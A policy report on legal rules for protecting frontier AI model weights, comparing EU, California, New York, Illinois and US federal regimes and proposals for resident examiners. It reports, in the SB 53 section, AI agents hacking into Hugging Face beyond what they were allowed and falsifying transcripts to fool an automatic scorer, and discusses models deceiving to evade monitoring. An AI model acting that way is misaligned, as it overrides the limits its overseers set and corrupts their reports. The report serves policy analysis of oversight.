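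Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the summer 2026 amendments widened the AI Office's enforcement role, which adds to its workload. The Office might manage one serious investigation with its present staff by borrowing experts, but it had at least two at once that summer.

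## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. Unlike the EU's rules, the three laws don't give officials a specific power to demand a developer's internal documents. They rely mainly on what developers publish about themselves and on the incidents they report. California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

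### SB 1047 and the veto

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers that often work for states), and the ability to shut the model down promptly. The bill set no fixed security level, but a court could have judged whether a developer took reasonable care, partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

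The developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy of that protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. It would have had to keep its test records for the same period, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The attorney general could have read unredacted copies of the protocol and the audit report on request.

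SB 1047 would also have covered companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to keep the IP addresses the customer logged in from and the time of every access or administrative action. These records could help trace a theft of weights from a rented cluster. None of the three state laws enacted later requires similar records.

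The fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $200 million, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it left out smaller models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and so could burden harmless uses of large models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied in a statement that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

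Newsom's point about how a model is used is weaker for theft than for other risks. A thief decides what to do with a stolen model, so the danger depends little on whether the developer's own uses are harmless.

### SB 53 and the company's own promises

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill exactly a year after the veto. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry.

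The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, and it covers a developer as soon as training begins. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, and the $500 million revenue test for that category includes affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security.

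This can penalise developers that promise more. Suppose developer A promises encrypted storage and hardware login keys, and developer B promises both plus a strict egress limit. If B's staff set the limit too high for a week, B has broken the law, while A has complied despite having no limit at all. B can also weaken its promise without anyone's approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. B's lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend vaguer wording.

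SB 53 does prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, so the developer can't advertise protection that it lacks. It must also keep for five years any passages it redacts from published documents. SB 1047 would have given officials a right to read such passages on request, but SB 53 does not.

California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law is clearer on this point than the EU AI Act, because lawyers still dispute how far the Act applies to unreleased models. However, the office receives no logs that it could use to check the developer's conclusions.

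Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, which is up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to report them.

#### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

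- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

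A developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The law's text largely supports Pho's reading. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no public account puts the damage close to $1 billion. Only the provision on deception arguably applies. Some agents falsified their transcripts, but METR found that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI could deny that this showed a materially increased risk of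 catastrophe.

OpenAI would have found it harder to make that argument under SB 1047. The bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of a developer's controls, if these demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If the July events met that test, OpenAI would have had to report them within 72 hours. The deadline would have been 23 July at the latest if the period began when OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents.

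#### Who can blow the whistle

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

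California's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. SB 1047 would have protected employees in general, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

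An engineer who maintains servers and notices weights leaving the network might therefore not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law. But since SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, weak security may not violate any law.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act close to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

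The final RAISE Act requires developers to report far fewer incidents involving model weights than the earlier version did. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the earlier version, which listed unauthorised access to a model's weights as an example of an incident that a developer had to report within 72 hours. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, keeps the 72-hour deadline but adopts California's definition, under which such access counts only if it results in death or injury.

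The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has, so delaying a formal conclusion doesn't give it extra time.

New York also has a stronger supervisor, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office will administer the Act, and large developers must pay for it. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that says who they are, who owns them and whom to contact. They must renew the statement at least every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

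The office can also write regulations, including additional reporting requirements. It might require developers to report weight thefts that haven't hurt anyone yet. A developer could challenge such a rule in court, since the legislature considered a wider definition and dropped it.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it to the safeguards that governments introduced for cars, electricity and air travel instead of banning them. Most of the text follows California's law. The main addition is an annual audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a step from transparency to verification.

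The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework and followed it, including its promises about model weights. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and explains any material deviation. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer failed to report an incident, because a different section of the Act covers incident reporting.

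Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The auditor can see all unredacted materials reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

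Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. The Act entitles those officials only to the redacted version, even if they ask for the full report. Suppose the auditor finds that 300 people can copy the weights when the framework allows 20. The developer could redact that finding if doing so was necessary to protect its cybersecurity, and the officials who decide on fines might never read it. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have asked for the full report.

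| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
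| Records the developer must keep | Redacted passages, 5 years | Redacted passages, 5 years | The same, plus full audit reports while a model is deployed and for 5 years after |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat |
| First annual summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

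### A theft that has not hurt anyone yet

Suppose a large developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone copied the weights of an unreleased model in early February, and nobody has been hurt. On a literal reading, the theft isn't a critical safety incident in any of the three states, so no deadline begins.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so the developer could have good evidence that the thieves were about to attack a hospital and still have no duty under these laws to warn anyone.

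On 20 March the thieves use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. On 22 March the developer connects the death to the stolen model. The table compares the resulting deadlines with those under the EU's code of practice and under the two stricter state texts that never took effect.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Report due | Days after the theft was discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
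| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The theft, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | 4 March | 3 |
| RAISE Act before its amendment | The theft, if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm | 4 March | 3 |
| EU code of practice | The theft | 6 March | 5 |
| New York and Illinois | The link to the death | 25 March | 24 |
| California | The link to the death | 6 April | 36 |

If further deaths were imminent on 22 March, all three states would require the developer to alert an authority by the next day, three weeks after it discovered the theft.

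If the thieves had instead stolen $900 million from banks without injuring anyone, the developer would apparently never have to report the theft of the weights to any of the three states. The damage would fall short of the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the provision on weights doesn't mention financial loss. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes thefts of weights that lead to property damage, but California's legislature used that definition only to protect employees.

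The access logs might not survive either. The five-year retention duty covers redacted passages of published documents, and none of the three laws requires a developer to keep its access logs. If the developer deletes logs after 30 days and doesn't make an exception for the theft, the oldest entry left on 22 March will date from 20 February, after the copying. The state could still fine the developer for breaking its own framework, but officials would have to find out about the theft and then prove what went wrong without the logs.

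### Reports and enforcement so far

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force, and no fine under it is publicly known. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the state exempts the reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027. The attorney general must begin publishing a similar summary of whistleblower reports at the same time.

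A low number in the first summary could mean that developers had few serious problems, that they failed to report the problems they had, or that those problems fell outside the definition, as the Hugging Face attack apparently did.

### The case for and against disclosure

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a useful source of evidence for future rules, as Ziosi and colleagues do, and adds that the law doesn't halt the development of a valuable technology in the meantime. SB 53 made disclosure compulsory for every large developer after legislators found that some companies' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

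Disclosure laws are easier to pass and cheaper to comply with than stricter ones. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, while no member of the Illinois House voted against SB 315. Because the three states use nearly the same definitions and list the same ten topics, a developer can probably write one framework for all of them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

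Security is less suited to public disclosure than most subjects because a precise description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. The company therefore has a legitimate reason to redact the details that matter most, and readers can see that a framework exists but not whether it would stop anyone. Someone outside the company has to be able to read the redacted details and act on them. Illinois splits these powers between the auditor, who will be able to read the details but can't impose a fine, and the attorney general, who can sue for a fine but has no right under the Act to the full report.

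The incident definition is a more serious weakness. The main argument for these laws is that states can learn from disclosure before they write stricter rules. To do that, they need reports of thefts and failures that did little damage, and the definition excludes most of these. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack publicly, but SB 53 apparently didn't require OpenAI to report it, and another company might not have disclosed it.

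A state could fix this without setting any security standard by requiring developers to report any confirmed theft of weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A rule limited to weights that have left the company's control would produce few reports. It would also add little work, since a company that discovers such a theft will be investigating it anyway. Developers might fairly object to a broader rule covering all "unauthorised access", because officials would receive too many reports of trivial cases, such as an employee opening a file without permission.

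California legislators unveiled new AI bills on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports one of them, AB 1, because he thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. A proposal described in PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) would also require independent auditors to work inside the companies. However, Congress could override much of this. A bipartisan federal draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

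## US federal rules on weight security: adopted, withdrawn and proposed

No federal rule now in operation requires every frontier developer in the United States to protect its model weights. The government came closest in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that set detailed security conditions for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it four months later, two days before companies had to start complying. Since then, federal policy has relied on voluntary testing and defence contracts, while the administration and some members of Congress have been trying to limit state laws.

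### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 set reporting requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. Developers had to tell the government who owned and held the weights, which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

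The order required developers to report on their security but set no minimum standard, so a developer could comply by reporting weak protection. The reports would still have let officials compare developers' defences before writing stricter rules.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology, proposed making the reports quarterly. Developers above the threshold and owners of very large computing clusters would have had to notify BIS of their current activities and their plans for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never adopted the proposal.

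### The export control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect a week before Biden left office. It tightened existing controls on AI chips and added one on model weights. Companies needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS did not apply the control to smaller models because companies already stored those models' weights around the world.

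An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. They could hold the weights abroad without a licence if the storage site met the security conditions, but not in China or other places under a US arms embargo. For most other companies, BIS would presume that a licence should be refused. The table applies these rules to a Californian developer with customers in Brazil.

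| What the developer wants to do | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| Keep the weights in California and serve Brazilians over the internet | Nothing |
| Store the weights in its own data centre in Brazil | No licence, if the site met the security conditions |
| Store them with a German company, in Germany or Brazil | No licence, if the site met the security conditions |
| Give them to a Brazilian company | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
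| Publish them for anyone to download | Nothing |

The licensing requirement could only limit the number of places where copies of the weights existed and make good security a condition of keeping a copy abroad. It could not stop a theft, because a thief would not apply for an export licence. The main weakness is therefore in the first row of the table. A developer that kept its weights at home and did not seek special approval for data centres abroad did not have to meet any minimum level of security.

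The control also did little to limit insiders' access within the United States. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country can count as an export, but BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States and the partner countries because developers employ many foreign researchers.

The rule reached further abroad than any state law, covering weights that a foreign company had trained on chips subject to US export law, even if the weights had never been in the United States. BIS also warned US cloud companies that they might be aiding a violation if they trained a covered model for a customer whose parent company was outside the partner countries. The cloud companies were to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

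### The security conditions

The conditions are in a supplement to the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the supplement in plain text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The conditions start from FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, and add requirements specific to AI.

| Area | Condition |
|---|---|
| Storage | Weights only on devices that no other organisation uses |
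| Interfaces | A monitored limit on output, set at what the interface needs for its legitimate purpose |
| Buildings | No windows in server areas; guards on patrol at all times, or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response |
| Staff | Vetting of everyone with access; a programme to detect insider threats |
| Logs | Records of usage, including use through outside interfaces and fine-tuning |
| Outside check | Yearly certification by an accredited assessor, available to BIS |
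| Retention | Records relating to the conditions, for five years |
| Official access | Records on request; audits of records and facilities |

The requirements in the last two rows applied to "validated end users", data centre companies that BIS approved in advance to receive large numbers of chips. A company that relied only on the exception for weights had to meet those in the other six.

For validated end users, the rule combined protection of weights, logging, a retention period and official access. BIS could ask for records without waiting for an incident, much as the SEC can with brokers. The rule didn't mention tamper-evident logs, but the high baseline of NIST's catalogue, on which FedRAMP High is built, includes cryptographic protection of audit records.

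#### The six-month test for interfaces

BIS dealt with egress limits differently from RAND. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the company had to restrict that interface to a few defined functions, such as answering prompts or fine-tuning, and secure it against extraction. For a one-terabyte model, this applied to interfaces that could send about half a megabit a second or more. A popular chatbot sends far more than that, so it would have had to use a restricted interface, as commercial chatbots generally do already. The rule therefore allowed commercial services that a low cap would have made impossible.

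The test did not restrict an interface that needed seven months to release the whole file, although such an interface would be more than 30 times faster than RAND's example for SL4, which releases 5% of the weights a year. BIS also applied the test to each interface separately. A thief using two seven-month interfaces at once would need only three and a half months, which is why RAND wants the hardware to cap the combined rate of all connections. The company still had to limit each interface to the rate its work required, but it set that rate itself.

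#### Vetting staff

Data centres were to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in China or another embargoed country. People who had worked for private companies based in those countries needed extra vetting. This rule is easier to apply than a judgment about each person's loyalty, but read literally, it would exclude a former clerk in a Chinese ministry and miss a spy with no such job on record.

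#### What a company stood to lose

A validated end user that broke the conditions could lose its status and its access to chips, which might have mattered more than a fine. A US company with the broadest approval could place up to half of its AI computing power abroad, but no more than 7% in any one country outside the partner group. It would have risked losing that permission if it neglected security.

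Ordinary export penalties can be large too. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a settlement of about $252 million with the chip equipment maker Applied Materials, twice the value of the transactions and the most the statute allowed. But a penalty based on a sale price is awkward to apply to weights, because a developer that copies them to its own data centre abroad makes no sale.

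### The exemption for open weights

BIS exempted every model whose developer had published its weights. It knew of no open model trained with 10^26 operations, and it judged that for now the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study open models for safety, and small companies could adapt them for uses such as translation.

This exemption led to two others. A company could fine-tune an open model and keep the result private without the control applying, provided the extra training stayed within a limit. The control also did not apply to closed models less capable than the best open one, which the EU's code of practice also exempts.

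The threshold would therefore have risen with open models. If a developer had published a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer have been controlled. The fine-tuning limit, which was the higher of 2 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the matching figure, would have risen to 5 × 10^25. BIS chose to compare models by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, though this can hide a closed model's lead in one dangerous skill. The EU's code gives no method for comparing models.

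The exemption also meant that a developer that could not get a licence to give its weights to one Brazilian company could lawfully publish them to the whole world, including the Chinese army. Few developers would give away a valuable model to avoid a licence, so this was probably not a practical loophole in 2025, but it meant the rule protected only weights that developers already wanted to keep secret.

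### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia was the most prominent of several AI companies that opposed the rule, according to Kharon, a trade-risk data firm. The rule limited how many advanced chips each country outside the partner group could receive. The standard allocation for 2025 to 2027 was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Approved data centres and countries that gave the US government assurances could receive more.

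Allies objected to being sorted into tiers. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the partner list, which left out Poland, Portugal and Austria, among others. On the day BIS announced the rule, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states.

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, for reasons that closely followed these complaints. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with regulatory requirements (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025), and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

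Most of these complaints concern chips and diplomacy. Only the one about regulatory burden clearly applies to the security conditions for weights, and the department could have kept those conditions while dropping the country tiers. Instead it withdrew the whole rule before the 15 January 2026 deadline for meeting the main conditions, so nobody knows what they would have cost or whether data centres could have met them.

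#### A rule that is on the books but not enforced

The Commerce Department ended enforcement with a press release. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether this was a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that it was. The department had argued that it was only announcing the start of a process, but GAO replied that the order not to enforce was already final and suspended duties for every company covered.

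GAO also found that the department had taken none of the formal steps needed to repeal the Diffusion Rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Miller & Chevalier reported in mid-2026 that BIS planned to repeal it formally by the end of September. In the meantime, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring it. GAO's opinion strengthens Congress's claim to review the decision, but GAO can't order BIS to enforce the rule.

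The Commerce Department has struggled to produce a substitute. In March 2026, it withdrew a draft rule on worldwide AI chip exports about two weeks after submitting it for White House review, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026).

### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The White House had withdrawn an earlier version after technology executives had already arrived for the signing ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026).

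The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the NSA will run the classified benchmarks. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan allowed 90 days.

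The order states that it is not intended to require licensing or approval of models before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may become almost compulsory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. That pressure could be real, but it applies to sharing models for testing and gives nobody a right to inspect access logs or check how the developer stores its weights.

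The order does make government access to a developer's model subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk" and other protections, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). These protections matter because every additional organisation with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of a leak. But a benchmark of a model's hacking skill measures how harmful a theft would be, not how easily the model could be stolen.

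### Security through defence contracts

Congress has taken a more binding approach with companies that sell AI to the military. Section 1513 of the annual defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. The Pentagon must then add the framework to its contract rules and its certification programme for contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon.

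Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA defines covered technology to include model weights, source code and training data, according to *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, a guide from OSIbeyond, which sells compliance services. The section could therefore also protect some of the know-how that most weight-security rules don't cover. The Pentagon must weigh the requirements' costs against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), so Congress has set neither a security level nor a retention period.

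The neighbouring section 1512 orders the Pentagon to set a department-wide policy on securing AI models, according to Lawfare. It also required the Pentagon to review its current practices and gaps and report to Congress by 31 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026). These duties are useful preparation for contract terms, but they fall on the department and do not by themselves bind developers.

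A contractor that knowingly misstates its security to get paid under a federal contract may be liable under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* reports that the Justice Department regularly reached settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without properly meeting them. At least for a developer with a large contract, this liability is a stronger incentive than state fines, which are capped.

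How well a contract protects a model depends on which copies of the weights it covers. Suppose a developer keeps one copy in a high-security military data centre and a hundred identical copies in commercial ones. If the terms apply only to the military copy, a thief can take the same file from the least protected commercial site. To protect the model, the Pentagon would have to demand equal security for every copy, and a developer with a much larger civilian business might decline the contract.

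### Federal moves against state laws

The administration has also tried to limit what states can require. A December 2025 executive order called for a single national AI policy and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) mentions it among the forerunners of the June order. Since the December order, the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026).

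A president can't cancel a state statute by executive order; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. A ruling on discrimination in Colorado would not by itself affect California's safety framework requirements. The bipartisan draft bill published in June 2026 is a greater threat to those requirements, since it would set up a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws.

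Supporters of a single national rule have a good argument on security, because a stolen model can do harm in any state and developers would rather build one set of defences. But the argument holds only if the federal rule includes security duties. If Congress blocked the state laws without putting comparable duties in their place, a developer without government contracts would no longer even have to keep its published promises about protecting weights.

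### What a federal security law could cover

A federal security law could cover inference providers, the companies that run models for customers, as well as developers. The three state laws impose duties on developers, but a cloud company that serves a model may hold a complete copy of the weights. The Diffusion Rule covered such companies only abroad, through its conditions on storage sites.

Large developers might support such a law partly because it would impose similar costs on their competitors. Legislators should therefore check whether each requirement stops thieves or mainly burdens smaller rivals.

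Congress could start from the conditions in the Diffusion Rule, apply them to weights stored in the United States, and replace the six-month test with a single cap on all interfaces combined. It would also have to extend the rule's retention and access duties beyond validated end users, the only parties they covered.

### Export control, procurement and direct regulation

| Route | Whom it reaches | How fast the government can write it | How easily it can withdraw it |
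|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Companies that send weights abroad, and foreign companies that train on controlled US chips | In months, without prior public comment | Very easily; a press release ended enforcement |
| Procurement | Companies that sell to the government, and sometimes their suppliers | Congress can act every year, but contract rules take longer | Fairly easily for new contracts; existing terms last until the parties change them |
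| Direct regulation by statute | Every company within its scope, including its domestic operations | Usually in years | Only by new legislation or a court ruling, though officials may enforce it weakly |

BIS can issue export controls quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect. BIS spent about a year studying the Diffusion Rule with other agencies, then put it into force immediately and invited comments afterwards. The docket records 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Earlier consultation might have revealed allies' objections while BIS could still change the tiers, and might have given the rule more defenders when the next administration took office.

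Direct regulation is much slower. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on frontier models only in August 2026. But changing an act once it is in force requires another act, and EU legislators had to approve even the postponement of the logging rules for high-risk systems.

Only direct regulation can cover a developer that keeps its weights in the United States and sells nothing to the government. Such a developer might also have the most dangerous model if companies begin to reserve their best systems for internal research. Congress could reduce delays by writing the duty to secure weights and the official right of access into a statute and letting an agency update the technical conditions. It could attach such a provision to the defence act it passes every year instead of waiting for a separate AI bill.

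## Outside auditors and resident examiners: proposals for access to developers

A law granting outsiders access to AI developers has to specify who may enter a company, what they may read and when. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes stationing federal examiners inside the leading AI companies. The document names no author or sponsor, so it is unclear whether anyone in Congress means to turn it into a bill.

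### A hazard scale and examiners inside the company

The framework starts with a common hazard scale. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. It could be used to decide which of RAND's security levels each model needs.

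The framework borrows the idea from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The comparison is imperfect. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which an engineer can calculate before the facility opens. Tests of an AI model show only the capabilities that testers managed to elicit, and a better technique may reveal more dangerous ones a month later. The agencies would need a rule for doubtful cases, such as assigning the higher level until tests justify the lower one.

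A dedicated team of examiners would then work inside each company developing the most advanced models and review safeguards as the company builds them. The examiners would have "full access to facilities and models" to check whether the safeguards fit the risk and protect the model from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. An examiner at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 could have asked why the on-call staff were letting the test continue, but only if someone had told the examiner about the alert.

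The framework's penalties appear only in a part on AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. A company that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its system could face civil liability and penalties for any harm that followed. The framework gives no amounts and sets no penalty for obstructing an examiner or for leaving a commercial model's weights unprotected. It also doesn't mention logs or how long to keep them.

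The bipartisan House draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would also require independent safety audits, and would override some state laws, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Senator Maria Cantwell wants mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, as Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in a letter to make independent audits compulsory and to require that models be examined before internal as well as public deployment.

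Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a weaker proposal in which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would presumably assemble that proof themselves, so it would be closer to a report than an inspection. Senate Democrats were still debating in late November how to set rules quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

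### How bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work

The framework cites the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants as models for resident examiners. Federal law lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examine "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath, even without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Every large bank gets a full on-site examination at least once a year, and the largest have teams assigned all year. The findings are confidential, and even the bank is not allowed to publish them. Confidentiality probably makes bankers more candid, but it also prevents the public from judging the examiners.

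The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors to power plants in the late 1970s. Under its inspection rule, 10 CFR 50.70, the operator must give them free office space and, once they have met the plant's security and radiation requirements, the same immediate access as a regular employee. The operator must also make sure that staff don't warn one another that an inspector is coming. A similar ban on warnings would work well at AI developers, since an examiner could arrive unannounced and watch a night shift handle an alert.

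An inspector who works among a company's staff for years may start to see things their way. The NRC therefore limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, normally to seven years, and the OCC rotates the examiners who lead its teams at large banks. A senior bank examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank he or she recently supervised. AI examiners would need similar limits and a ban on owning the developer's shares. The temptation to go easy on a possible future employer would be stronger than in banking if a developer could offer several times a civil servant's pay.

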